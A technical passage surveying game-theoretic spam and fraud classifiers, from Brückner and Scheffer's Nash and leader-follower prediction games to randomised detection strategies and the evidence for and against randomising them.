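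In this example the extra equilibria disappear once ρ_C · ρ_A reaches ¼, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. Brückner and colleagues saw something similar on real email. Their algorithms reached the same equilibrium from different starting points whenever the condition held, and still did so when ρ_C · ρ_A was up to four times too small. With much smaller products, some runs did not converge or ended at different equilibria. (The text describes these products as 8 and 16 times too small, but the legend of the plot implies 16 and 64.)

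### The proof and the error it corrected

To prove uniqueness, Brückner and colleagues first give each message its own sender. They then take the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice, multiply it by a suitable positive number, and stack the results into one vector g. If u is an equilibrium, no player can gain by moving away from it, so g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0 for every other point v. If v were also an equilibrium, then g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0 as well. Adding the two inequalities gives

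(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) ≤ 0

The theorem's conditions ensure that this product is positive for any two different points, so there cannot be a second equilibrium.

The product is always positive if the matrix J of derivatives of g is positive definite, which means that vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. The proof splits J into three parts. The curvature condition ensures that the first part never contributes a negative amount to vᵀJv, and the third condition does the same for the last part. The condition on the penalties makes the middle part positive definite.

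Brückner and Scheffer had published an earlier version of the theorem in 2009, and Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. That proof split J into two parts, showed that all the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum. This does not follow. The matrices

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | | 4 | 1 | |

both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalues 6 and −2. Positive eigenvalues would not have been enough anyway, because J is generally not symmetric. For the matrix on the left and v = (1, −1), vᵀJv is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. The 2012 theorem needs its conditions on curvature and penalties to close this hole.

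### Finding the equilibrium

The paper gives two algorithms that avoid jumping from one best response to the next. The first computes both players' best responses but moves only part of the way towards them. It picks a step that reduces the weighted total of how much each player could reduce its loss by deviating alone. This total is zero only at an equilibrium. The algorithm usually needs only a few steps, but each requires solving several optimisation problems.

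The second algorithm takes a trial step down each player's gradient, recomputes the gradients at the trial point, and uses the new gradients for the real step. It doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step, but it often needs several thousand steps. Neither algorithm was clearly faster, and the first took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier.

### When the classifier moves first

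Brückner and Scheffer use the same costs for a leader-follower game. Once the classifier has chosen w, the adversary minimises, for each message,

a_i · ℓ_A(w·x′, y_i) + (ρ_A/2n) · ‖x′ − x_i‖²

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to x′ is zero:

a_i · ℓ_A′(w·x′, y_i) · w + (ρ_A/n) · (x′ − x_i) = 0

The first term is a multiple of w, so x′ − x_i must be one too. In other words, the adversary moves the message along the weight vector, because moving in any other direction would add to the distance without changing the score. If we write x_i′ = x_i + t_i w, the new score is w·x_i + t_i‖w‖², and a single equation determines t_i:

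t_i = −(n a_i/ρ_A) · ℓ_A′(w·x_i + t_i‖w‖², y_i)

The left side increases with t_i and, because ℓ_A is convex, the right side is nonincreasing. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, so the best response is unique.

The classifier can now replace the adversary's whole optimisation problem with these n equations. Its own problem becomes

minimise Σ c_i · ℓ_C(w·x_i + t_i‖w‖², y_i) + (ρ_C/2) · ‖w‖² over w and t_1, …, t_n

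subject to the equation for t_i for every message

Nested optimization problems are NP-hard in general, but this one reduces to a single problem with smooth constraints if every point in the feature space corresponds to a message the adversary could send. The resulting problem is usually not convex, but sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of quadratic approximations, can find a point that satisfies the conditions for a local optimum. This method requires ℓ_C to be twice continuously differentiable and ℓ_A to be three times continuously differentiable.

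### Linear loss and uneven margins

The simplest case is an adversary whose loss is the score itself, ℓ_A(z) = z. The slope is then always 1. If all messages count equally, t_i = −1/ρ_A, and the adversary lowers every score by the same amount:

κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A

Suppose the classifier applies the hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − y·z), to the scores after the adversary has lowered them. In terms of the original scores, the loss is therefore zero under these conditions:

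- w·x_i ≥ 1 + κ for spam
- w·x_i ≤ −(1 − κ) for innocent mail

This is a support vector machine with uneven margins, a method that Li and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 for classifying documents. If ‖w‖² is 4 and ρ_A is 8, for example, κ is 0.5. Spam then needs an original score of at least 1.5, but innocent mail needs only −0.5 or less. After the adversary has acted, these scores become 1 and −1. As the adversary's penalty for modification grows, κ approaches zero and the method becomes the ordinary support vector machine.

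In the 2003 method the designer chooses κ in advance, whereas here it depends on the weights. Brückner and Scheffer call this the only difference, and state that suitable parameters make the two methods equivalent. But the problem is convex when κ is fixed, while in the game it can have several local optima, because increasing ‖w‖² makes the senders of innocent messages lower their scores further, which reduces the loss on those messages. If half the messages are innocent and all count equally, the penalty on large weights makes the problem convex whenever ρ_C · ρ_A ≥ 1. This is the same bound as for a unique Nash equilibrium with logistic losses.

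An adversary with a linear loss puts as much effort into messages that already pass as into ones the filter would flag. The logistic loss log(1 + e^z) is more realistic because its slope is close to zero for very low scores. If ‖w‖² is 4 and ρ_A is 2, the linear version lowers every score by 2. The logistic version lowers a score of 1 to 0 but only moves −2.9 to −3.0. It also lowers 4.9 to 3.0, although the filter still flags that message. The spammer in the 2004 game would have left it unchanged.

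A third version sets the adversary's loss to the negative of the classifier's, as in a zero-sum game. The derivation above then fails, because a function and its negative can both be convex only if the function is linear. Brückner and Scheffer instead limit how far each message can move and minimise the loss after the most harmful move. With the hinge loss, this is an existing method, the support vector machine for invariances.

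### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested these classifiers on four collections of real email, sorted by date. The collections were messages from an email service provider (169,612); public mailing lists combined with spam caught by spam traps (128,117); private mail (108,178); and the public TREC 2007 collection (75,496). They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times with different samples.

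They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and compared the methods on each block by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses for the two strongest methods.

| Opponent | Leader-follower, logistic loss | Nash logistic regression |
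|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 to 6 | 72 to 0 |
| Logistic regression | 57 to 5 | 72 to 0 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 to 18 | 40 to 6 |
| Leader-follower, worst-case loss | 48 to 9 | 57 to 2 |
| Leader-follower, linear loss | 23 to 10 | 33 to 17 |
| Each other | 16 to 14 | 14 to 16 |

The leader-follower method with logistic loss won more often than it lost against every other method, as Brückner and Scheffer emphasise, but its lead over Nash regression was only 16 to 14, with 50 comparisons undecided. Nash regression also did better than the leader-follower method against all the other methods. The tests therefore give little reason to prefer one order of moves to the other. They do give reason to model the adversary's own interests, since both methods clearly beat the worst-case version.

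The 80 comparisons are also far from independent, because they cover only four collections and use the same 20 trained models for every block of a collection. On TREC 2007, which spans only April to July 2007, the game-based methods had no significant advantage over logistic regression. Brückner and Scheffer believe that the mail hardly changed over such a short period. The advantage shrank as the number of training messages grew.

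In 2012, Brückner and colleagues repeated the comparison with their corrected theory and a Nash version of the support vector machine, which needs a smooth replacement for the hinge loss because the hinge loss has a corner. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 to 2, and Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 to 5.

None of the spammers in these collections had seen the filters under test. The comparisons measure how well a filter copes with several years of real change in spam, some of it caused by other filters, but not how spammers would respond to this one. To study that, Brückner and colleagues simulated an adversary who plays its equilibrium strategy. On the service provider's mail, the F-measures were:

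| | Unaltered mail | Mail altered by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Nash logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The Nash filter loses some accuracy when there is no attack and gains a smaller amount when there is one. On the mailing-list collection, however, it lost only 0.003 on unaltered mail and gained 0.018 under attack.

The model allows every sender to adapt, but legitimate senders have little to gain from changing messages that already pass. On the provider's mail, the simulated adversary added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, compared with 0.7 added and 1.0 deleted for legitimate messages.

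Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_A from newer mail held out of training, but its value made almost no difference on that mail, even though it mattered on the later test mail. They therefore used fixed values. Both papers counted every message equally for both players, so neither tested unequal costs. Their results are of little use for judging a filter for which a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed spam.

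### An exact solution for squared losses

The leader-follower method may stop at a local optimum, but a global one is within reach if both players use squared losses. In this version the classifier predicts a number. Item i has a true value y_i, and the adversary wants the prediction to be z_i. For a spam filter, y_i would be +1 or −1 and z_i would be −1 for every message. The adversary changes x_i to minimise

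(w·x′ − z_i)² + γ‖x′ − x_i‖²

where γ sets the cost of changes. As before, it moves the item along w. Solving for the new prediction gives

(w·x_i + α z_i)/(1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the adversary's target. The larger the weights, the closer the prediction comes to the target. The classifier then has to minimise

Σ [(w·x_i + α z_i)/(1 + α) − y_i]²

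subject to ‖w‖² = γα. The problem is still not convex, because w also appears in the denominator through α.

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found the first exact method in 2020. According to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the method repeatedly guesses the lowest achievable loss, checks whether the guess is too high or too low, and halves the remaining range. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns must make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. In their tests, the method had to solve about 30 of these programs.

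Wang, Chen and colleagues showed that one is enough. Let f be the numerator of the total loss when written as a single fraction, f/(1 + α)². A loss of μ is a lower bound if f − μ(1 + α)² is never negative when ‖w‖²/γ − α = 0. Checking this directly would mean checking every w. But all the expressions are quadratic in w and α, so a result called the S-lemma applies. It states that the bound holds exactly when some number λ makes

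f − μ(1 + α)² + λ(‖w‖²/γ − α)

non-negative for all w and α, whether or not they satisfy the constraint. This condition is a semidefinite constraint on μ and λ, and the largest μ that satisfies it is the minimum loss.

A change of coordinates then turns the semidefinite program into a much smaller second-order cone program, which is faster to solve. With 1,000 items and 2,000 features, the original method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The paper reports a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but this excludes the 0.41 seconds needed to change coordinates. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times.

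In tests on 1,599 red wines, a simulated producer altered the measurements to raise the predicted quality of poor wines. The exact methods had a lower average error than both ridge regression, which ignores manipulation, and Brückner and Scheffer's method. The producer behaved just as the model assumed, so the tests show that a better solution to the game reduces error, but they don't show whether the game describes real producers.

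Squared loss also suits classification less well than logistic loss. It penalises the filter for giving obvious spam a score of 3 instead of 1, and it gives a spammer a reason to change a message that scores −3, even though that message already passes easily.

### Moving the problem onto a sphere

Changing coordinates becomes slow when there are tens of thousands of features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid that step by replacing w and α with

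w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

Because ‖w‖² = γα, the new variables always satisfy ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so they describe a point on a sphere. The prediction after manipulation becomes

(√γ/2) w̃·x_i + ((1 + α̃)/2) z_i

The change of variables removes the denominator and makes the prediction linear. The classifier now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. The change of variables is the stereographic projection, which maps a plane onto a sphere. Weights of zero go to the south pole, and weights that grow without limit approach the north pole.

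A sphere is not a convex set, but mathematicians have studied this kind of problem thoroughly and have an exact test for a global optimum. Write r for the point (w̃, α̃) and the loss as rᵀHr + 2g·r plus a constant. A point r on the sphere is globally optimal exactly when some number λ satisfies both

(H + λI)r = −g

and the requirement that H + λI has no negative eigenvalues. The first equation alone identifies only stationary points, where no small move along the sphere changes the loss to first order.

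The time needed to get within ε of the minimum loss is roughly proportional to N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data. This suits email, since most messages contain few of the words in the vocabulary. With 15,000 items, 30,000 features and 0.1% of the entries nonzero, the cone program took 1,082 seconds and the new method took 0.24. Li and Liu (2024) later analysed the resulting predictor's errors in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* and concluded that the predictor was reliable.

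Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the same problem using two copies of the solution. The first minimises the loss and need not lie on the sphere, the second is the nearest point on the sphere, and a penalty ρ pulls the two together. The main calculation uses the same matrix in every iteration, so the algorithm needs to factorise it only once.

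With 15,000 items, 30,000 features and 0.01% of entries nonzero, the new algorithm took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 seconds for the 2022 method and 342 seconds for the cone program. The 2022 method was faster when there were many more items than features. With 90,000 items, it took 2.8 seconds and the new algorithm took 9.0 seconds. On real data, the new algorithm's losses differed from the cone program's by less than 0.01%.

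The proof does not establish the "global optimality" in the title, however. Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches stationary points, then argue that every such point is globally optimal because the problem has strong duality (its minimum equals the best lower bound that λ can give). Strong duality guarantees that a global optimum passes the two-part test above, but not that every stationary point does.

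A small example shows that the algorithm can end in the wrong place. Let γ be 4, and take two items with one feature, whose values are 3 and 0. Both true values are 0, and the adversary's targets are 0 and 2. The classifier's loss is

(36α + 4α²)/(1 + α)²

The best weight is zero, where there is no loss. As the weight grows, the loss rises to about 10 and then falls towards 4, so the north pole is a local minimum on the sphere. If the algorithm starts at or near the north pole with ρ = 10 and its correction term at the usual starting value of zero, it converges to the pole. The weight then grows without limit, and the predictions approach those the adversary wants. At the north pole, λ is −2 and H + λI has a negative eigenvalue, so a user who ran the 2022 test on the final answer would detect the failure and could restart from another point.

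## Why the classifier should randomise, and how to compute the mixture

The original three-word filter lets a spammer escape by adding one word, and the best fixed rule prevents this only by blocking every innocent message that contains "free". A partly random filter can do better than both. Suppose its operators announce how likely it is to flag each kind of message, but nobody can predict its decision on a particular message. The table gives these probabilities and the spammer's expected profit from each option. The filter always passes messages without "free".

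| Original words | Detection probability | Profit if unaltered | Profit with "meeting" added | Profit with "thanks" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| free, thanks | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| free, meeting | 1/3 | 1 | – | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 1.5 | – | – |

For example, a message with only "free" never gets through. Adding "meeting" gives it a 2/3 chance of delivery, for an expected gain of 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, which equals the cost of the word. Adding both words guarantees delivery but leaves a net loss of 0.5. The spammer never gains by adding words, although in two cases it breaks even.

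If the spammer leaves its messages alone when it has nothing to gain, the filter catches 0.576 + 0.144 × 2/3 + 0.064 × 1/3 = 69.3% of spam. It flags 5.3% of innocent mail. Its average utility is therefore 0.693 − 5.5 × 0.053 = 0.400, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed rule. The random filter blocks less innocent mail but lets more spam through, so the spammer also does better, with 0.46 per spam instead of 0.3.

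The operators should not assume that the spammer will leave its message unchanged in the two cases where adding "meeting" only breaks even. If it added the word in both cases, the filter's utility would fall to −0.08. Raising the detection probability for "free, meeting" to 0.34 and lowering the one for "free, thanks" to 0.66 makes both disguises unprofitable, and the utility is still 0.399.

### Where the probabilities come from

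Adding a word costs 1 and delivery is worth 1.5, so a word is worth adding only if it lowers the detection probability by more than 2/3. The filter can therefore lower its detection probability by up to 2/3 for each added word without encouraging disguises. A fixed rule can't make such partial reductions because its detection probabilities can only be 0 or 1.

Flagging all messages of one kind adds that kind's share of spam to the filter's utility and subtracts 5.5 times its share of innocent mail. With no disguises, the net change is 0.411 for "free", 0.034 for "free, thanks", −0.101 for "free, meeting" and −0.094 for all three words. The filter should always flag messages with only "free", so it must flag "free, meeting" at least a third of the time. It should never flag messages with all three words, so it can flag "free, thanks" at most 2/3 of the time.

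The operators could not do better with a mixture that gave the spammer a reason to disguise some messages. If the spammer turned one kind of message into another because the second was much less likely to be caught, the operators could lower the detection probability of the first kind until the spammer gained nothing by disguising it. The spammer would then send the original, and the filter would catch it at least as often as it had caught the disguised version, while flagging less innocent mail.

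To put the probabilities into practice, the program can use a recipe from *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. It draws a number t at random between 0 and 1 and flags the message if its detection probability is at least t. Here this amounts to choosing among three fixed rules with equal probability:

- flag "free" only when neither other word is present
- flag "free" without "meeting", like the original filter
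- flag "free" except when all three words are present

The draw must stay secret until the spammer has acted. If the spammer saw which rule had been drawn, the classifier would earn −0.165, −0.275 or 0.136 depending on the rule, an average of −0.101. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a network defender who chooses at random which connections to monitor. If the attacker sees the choice before acting, the defender earns an average of the fixed choices' payoffs, which cannot exceed the best of them.

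### The equilibrium when nobody commits

The 0.400 depends on the operators' commitment. If spam arrives unaltered, they would do better to stop flagging "free, meeting" and always flag "free, thanks". In a Nash equilibrium the operators can't gain by changing the filter, so the spammer has to disguise just enough mail to bring both kinds of message to odds of exactly 5.5.

The spammer does this by adding "meeting" to 17.5% of its messages that contain only "free" and to 23.6% of those that contain "free" and "thanks". The filter uses the same detection probabilities as before, and the spammer still earns 0.46 per spam because these disguises break even. But more spam gets through, and the filter's utility is only 0.310. This pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium of the game, which has no equilibrium in fixed strategies.

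### Replacing classifiers with detection probabilities

Dritsoula and colleagues analyse a general game in which a classifier randomises. Their adversary does not start with an item and disguise it. It chooses any item v from a finite set V, and a reward R(v) measures how much that item is worth to it. A heavily disguised attack, for example, would have a low reward. If the classifier flags the item, the adversary pays a detection cost c_d:

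U_A(v, C) = R(v) − c_d · [1 if C flags v, otherwise 0]

The classifier loses whatever the adversary gains, and also pays c_fa for each false alarm. If a share p of all items is malicious, its utility per malicious item is

U_C(v, C) = −U_A(v, C) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (share of innocent items that C flags)

There are 2^|V| possible classifiers, where |V| is the number of items. But as in the three-word game, a mixture of them affects the expected utilities only through each item v's detection probability π(v). The classifier can achieve any set of detection probabilities with the random-number recipe, so it can choose the |V| numbers π(v) directly.

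Adding the false-alarm costs to the adversary's utility makes the game zero-sum without changing any best responses. So in the original game, the classifier's equilibrium strategy maximises the utility it is guaranteed against any adversary, including one that follows an automated script instead of playing optimally. It also follows that the classifier gets the same utility in every equilibrium of the original game, although the adversary may not.

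### Why thresholds on the reward are enough

The classifier can do even with far fewer rules. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that it loses nothing by using only thresholds on the reward, meaning rules that flag every item worth at least a certain amount to the adversary. If innocent people sometimes send each of the items, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the adversary never sends an item, the classifier never flags it at equilibrium, because doing so would only cause false alarms.
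2. All the items that the adversary does send must give it the same expected utility, R(v) − c_d · π(v). An item with a higher reward must therefore have a higher detection probability.
3. An item that the adversary never sends has a detection probability of zero, so its utility is its full reward. That reward cannot exceed what the adversary gets from the items it sends, or the adversary would switch.

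The detection probability therefore never falls as the reward rises. This means the classifier can draw a random number and flag every item whose detection probability is at least that number, which is the same as drawing a random threshold on the reward. (Items that innocent people never send need a separate argument, because the classifier can flag them without causing false alarms, but the utilities are the same.) With |V| items, the classifier needs to consider at most |V| + 1 thresholds, including one so high that it flags nothing. For 100 items, that means at most 101 rules, instead of the roughly 10^30 possible ways to choose which items to flag.

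These rules look quite different from the odds threshold for ordinary data. The odds still matter, but the adversary now controls them. Whenever a detection probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the classifier must be indifferent between flagging the item and passing it. The adversary must therefore send the item with probability

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P(v|−)

This brings the item's odds of being malicious to c_fa/c_d, the classifier's threshold in this game. So the adversary copies the pattern of innocent behaviour, but only among the items most valuable to it.

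### A game with three rewards

Suppose three items are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the adversary, and they make up 60%, 30% and 10% of innocent traffic. The detection cost is 2, a false alarm costs 1, and 10% of all traffic is malicious. Then

((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) = 9 × 1/2 = 4.5

The adversary can send the item worth 3 with probability up to 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 before the classifier would want to flag it every time. It sends the item worth 2 with the remaining probability, 0.55. This is below that item's threshold of 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.35, so the classifier always passes it.

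For the adversary to use both items, they must be equally good. The item worth 2 always passes, so

3 − 2π = 2

and the classifier flags the item worth 3 half the time. The adversary never sends the item worth 1. The table compares this mixture with the four threshold rules, when the adversary best responds to each.

| Items flagged | Adversary's utility | False-alarm cost | Classifier's utility |
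|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| worth 3 | 2 | 0.9 | −2.9 |
| worth 2 or 3 | 1 | 3.6 | −4.6 |
| all | 1 | 9 | −10 |
| worth 3, half the time | 2 | 0.45 | −2.45 |

Always flagging the item worth 3 holds the adversary to the same utility as the mixture, but causes twice as many false alarms.

In the general solution, each threshold inside the range the classifier uses has a probability equal to the increase in reward from the item below, divided by c_d. Here it is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The false-alarm cost affects only where the range starts, so the players' behaviour can stay the same over a wide interval of costs and then change abruptly. In this example, the classifier flags the top item half the time for any false-alarm cost between about 0.56 and 2.22. Above 2.22, it flags nothing and the adversary always takes 3.

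### When detection takes away the reward

In this model, the adversary keeps its reward even if the classifier catches it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fit email spam, because the recipient never sees a blocked message. It suits a publisher of fake news or a malicious app, who can earn advertising money before being detected and then mainly loses the chance to earn more. The model also uses the same penalty for every detected attack, although Dritsoula and colleagues note that fines for tax fraud usually depend on the amount.

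Roussillon and Loiseau remove both restrictions in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers*. Their adversary may be one of m types, and the classifier knows how common each type is but not which one it is facing. An item v is worth u_i(v) to type i if it passes and costs that type d_i(v) if the classifier flags it. Both can be any function of the item. Type i's expected utility from sending v is then

u_i(v) − π(v) · [u_i(v) + d_i(v)]

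Suppose the classifier wants to hold type i to a utility of at most G_i. Setting this expression equal to G_i and solving gives the lowest detection probability that is enough. Since the classifier has to deal with all the types at once, it uses the highest of these values:

π_G(v) = max over i of [u_i(v) − G_i] / [u_i(v) + d_i(v)], or 0 if this is negative

The whole strategy now depends on m numbers, however many items there are. If the classifier lowers them, adversaries gain less but more innocent items get flagged. The best choice maximises

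−p · Σ p_i G_i − (1 − p) · Σ C_fa(v) · P(v|−) · π_G(v)

where p_i is the share of adversaries of type i and C_fa(v) is the cost of flagging an innocent v. This function is concave, so a search that keeps improving it cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

The game with three rewards has one type, and its only parameter is the adversary's utility, G. Per malicious item, lowering G from 3 towards 2 gains the classifier 1 per unit and adds 0.45 per unit in false-alarm losses. Lowering G below 2 would also require flagging the second item, which would raise those losses to 1.8 per unit. The best value is therefore 2, which gives the same mixture as before.

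### How opposed the players' interests must be

The result relies on the classifier losing whatever the adversary gains, with false alarms as the only exception. But the conversion of the three-word game to a constant-sum one shows that a weaker condition is enough. For any item that an adversary might send, the difference between catching and missing it must be worth the same to both players, or differ by a constant factor. In the three-word game, it is worth 2 to the filter and 1.5 to the spammer for every spam message, so the condition holds. (Averages over all mail halve these values, because half the mail is spam.)

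The method therefore finds the right detection probabilities, but the utility it guarantees counts the spammer's spending, rescaled to the filter's units, as a benefit to the filter. For the three-word filter, the guarantee is 0.400. When the spammer adds "meeting" at every tie, that spending comes to 0.72 × 2/1.5 = 0.96 per spam, or 0.48 averaged over all mail, so the filter's actual utility is 0.400 − 0.48 = −0.08. Dritsoula and colleagues' game avoids this problem because the classifier gains everything their adversary pays.

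The condition fails if the factor varies among the items that one adversary can choose from. A message that steals a password might earn the sender as much as an advertisement for pills but do the recipient far more harm. The operators would want to catch it more often than they would if they considered only the sender's payoffs, and the game would no longer reduce to a zero-sum one. Finding an equilibrium could then be as hard as in general games.

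### Training on a sample

When there are many features, the formula can't be evaluated for every possible item, so Roussillon and Loiseau take N labelled examples and replace the exact averages in the formula with averages over the examples. They then find the best G with a linear program, whose size depends on N and not on the number of possible items. The method requires each type's payoffs for the sampled items and the range within which each G_i must lie. The distribution of innocent items and the share of each type don't have to be known, because the sample reflects both.

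The malicious examples are used only to estimate how common each type is. Their features do not matter because, in the model, future adversaries choose new items in response to the classifier.

As N grows, the chance that this method finds an exactly optimal G approaches 1 exponentially fast, though the rate may be very low in some games. The expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. In a simulated bank-fraud game with 25,692 possible payment amounts, 5,000 examples were usually enough for a nearly optimal result.

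Another simulation had four adversary types and 19 yes-or-no features, so there were 524,288 possible items. Training on only 100 examples gave nearly optimal results there too, but such results were easy to get in that game. All the payoffs were random numbers between 10 and 20 and only 10% of the items were malicious, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have lost only about 2% more than the best one.

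The classifier can also adjust G as items arrive. It lowers G_i slightly after each item from an adversary of type i, and when an innocent item arrives that it might have flagged, it raises the parameter responsible. The adjustments become smaller over time. The difference between the method's total loss and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of items received. Learning a separate detection probability for each item would give a similar bound, but with a term proportional to the number of possible items.

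### An illustration with card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau applied the method to 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount A of each payment. A fraudster gains A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. With one type of fraudster, the formula becomes

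π(A) = 1 − G/A for amounts above G, and 0 for smaller ones

A fraudster who tries to take an amount A above G succeeds with probability G/A, so the expected gain is G however large A is.

The results depended heavily on the false-alarm cost. With ℓ = 0.006, the bank flagged €700 payments with a probability of about 0.9, and G was roughly €70. With ℓ = 0.074, the probability fell to about 0.1 and G rose to roughly €630.

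Lowering G by €1 saves the bank €1 per fraud but raises the expected false-alarm cost by €ℓ for every honest payment above G. This increase is the same for all such payments because the chance of blocking rises more for smaller payments, which exactly offsets the lower cost of blocking them. The bank should therefore choose G so that about 0.0017/ℓ of honest payments are above it. These are the largest 29% of honest payments in the first case and the largest 2.3% in the second.

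Roussillon and Loiseau present this as an illustration, not as a system ready for use. One problem is that each fraudster in the model makes only one payment. With G at €70, a thief could take €700 by making ten payments of €70, with no risk of being blocked.

### Several adversaries sharing the same cover

When there are several types of adversary, they compete for the cover that innocent traffic provides. For any item that the classifier flags only some of the time, the types' total activity, weighted by the value of detection, must equal the cost of false alarms on that item. So if one type sends more of it, the others must send less.

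Roussillon and Loiseau show the effect in a game with 101 items, numbered 0 to 100. One adversary prefers high numbers, the other prefers low ones, and innocent traffic is concentrated around 20. When the two adversaries are equally common, the one that prefers high numbers can use more rewarding items than if it were alone, because the classifier has less reason to concentrate on it. It loses most of this advantage when the other makes up only 5% of adversaries. The adversary that prefers low numbers then does very well, because it is rare and many innocent people send the items it prefers.

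### Recent evidence for randomising

Most theory about strategic behaviour still uses fixed classifiers. Pinot and colleagues argued against this in their work on image classifiers, proving that some randomised classifier outperforms any fixed one in their game. Against a strong attack on a standard set of small images, their mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

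*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the argument to people who adjust their features to get a favourable decision and who know the mixture but not which classifier will be drawn. The best mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier, because always using the same classifier is a special case of a mixture. However, the best mixture is strictly better only in some cases.

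For two classifiers used with equal probability, they identify three ways in which mixing can help:

- People who could satisfy either classifier but not both have to choose one, and get accepted only half the time.
- People who would pay for certain acceptance may not pay for a 50% chance, so they leave their features alone.
- People whom one of the classifiers already accepts may settle for a 50% chance instead of paying to satisfy the other as well.

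The second and third effects both occur in the three-word filter. Spammers leave spam with only "free" unaltered because adding "meeting" no longer guarantees delivery, and they leave spam with "free" and "thanks" unaltered because a third of it already gets through. Mixing can backfire if the people it discourages from adapting are mostly honest applicants whom the classifiers wrongly reject. This cannot happen with the spam filter, because innocent senders do not adapt.

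Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about card fraud, consumer credit and houses. At the cost of changing features that most favoured the mixture, its accuracy was higher than that of the best fixed tree by 0.13, 0.08 and 0.15 respectively. These figures are best cases from a single split of the data. The mixture had no advantage when the cost was so high that nobody changed their features, or so low that everyone could satisfy both trees. Using more than two trees helped little.

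They also compared randomising with keeping a fixed classifier secret. Secrecy worked as well or better at first, but people who shared the decisions they received could work out which tree was in use. On the card-fraud data, the secret tree's accuracy fell below the mixture's within 100 shared decisions. The mixture kept its advantage because even full knowledge of it does not reveal the next draw. They acknowledge that the mixture can treat two people with identical features differently, and that people may need audited or publicly verifiable randomness to trust it.

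### Evidence against

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a learner who updates a classifier as people arrive one at a time. Earlier work on this setting by Ahmadi and colleagues showed that a learner who hides the draw may fall behind the best fixed rule by an amount proportional to the number of people, while a learner who reveals it can avoid this.

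This doesn't contradict the result for the three-word filter. People in the online model are either able to make a change or not, and they face no penalty for making one that might fail, so uncertainty deters them less. The randomness mainly protects the learner from an opponent who chooses which people arrive. If some rule in the learner's family makes no mistakes, randomising can reduce mistakes over a short period, but Hutton and colleagues prove that over a long enough period it cannot beat the known lower limit on mistakes for deterministic learners.

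### Trying again

A more practical objection is that a spammer can resend a message. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can resubmit the same input for free. If a randomised classifier catches an item with probability p on each independent try, it catches all N tries with probability p^N, which is about 35% for p = 0.9 and N = 10. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the input.

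They tested this on a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote. As the number of tries grew, its accuracy fell below that of a version that always used the same noise. They argue more generally that the robustness of such defences does not come from randomness, but one of their results supports this less clearly. A defence that was 88% accurate with fresh noise each time was only 67% accurate with a single fixed noise pattern, though alternating between three patterns restored the 88% accuracy.

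An attacker can also learn about the classifier by repeating queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomised version of its own method because an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appeared. If both outputs are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper says five). *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) finds that averaging several answers to each query greatly weakens earlier randomised defences. Attacks that averaged answers succeeded almost 80% of the time against one of these defences and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence multiplies the classifier's scores by a random number, and drawing that number from a wider range forces the attacker to make more queries.

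Learning the probabilities from repeated decisions gives people no advantage against Geary and Gouk's mixture, because the model assumes they already know them. The mixture does not protect against one person trying repeatedly, since the model gives each person only one decision.

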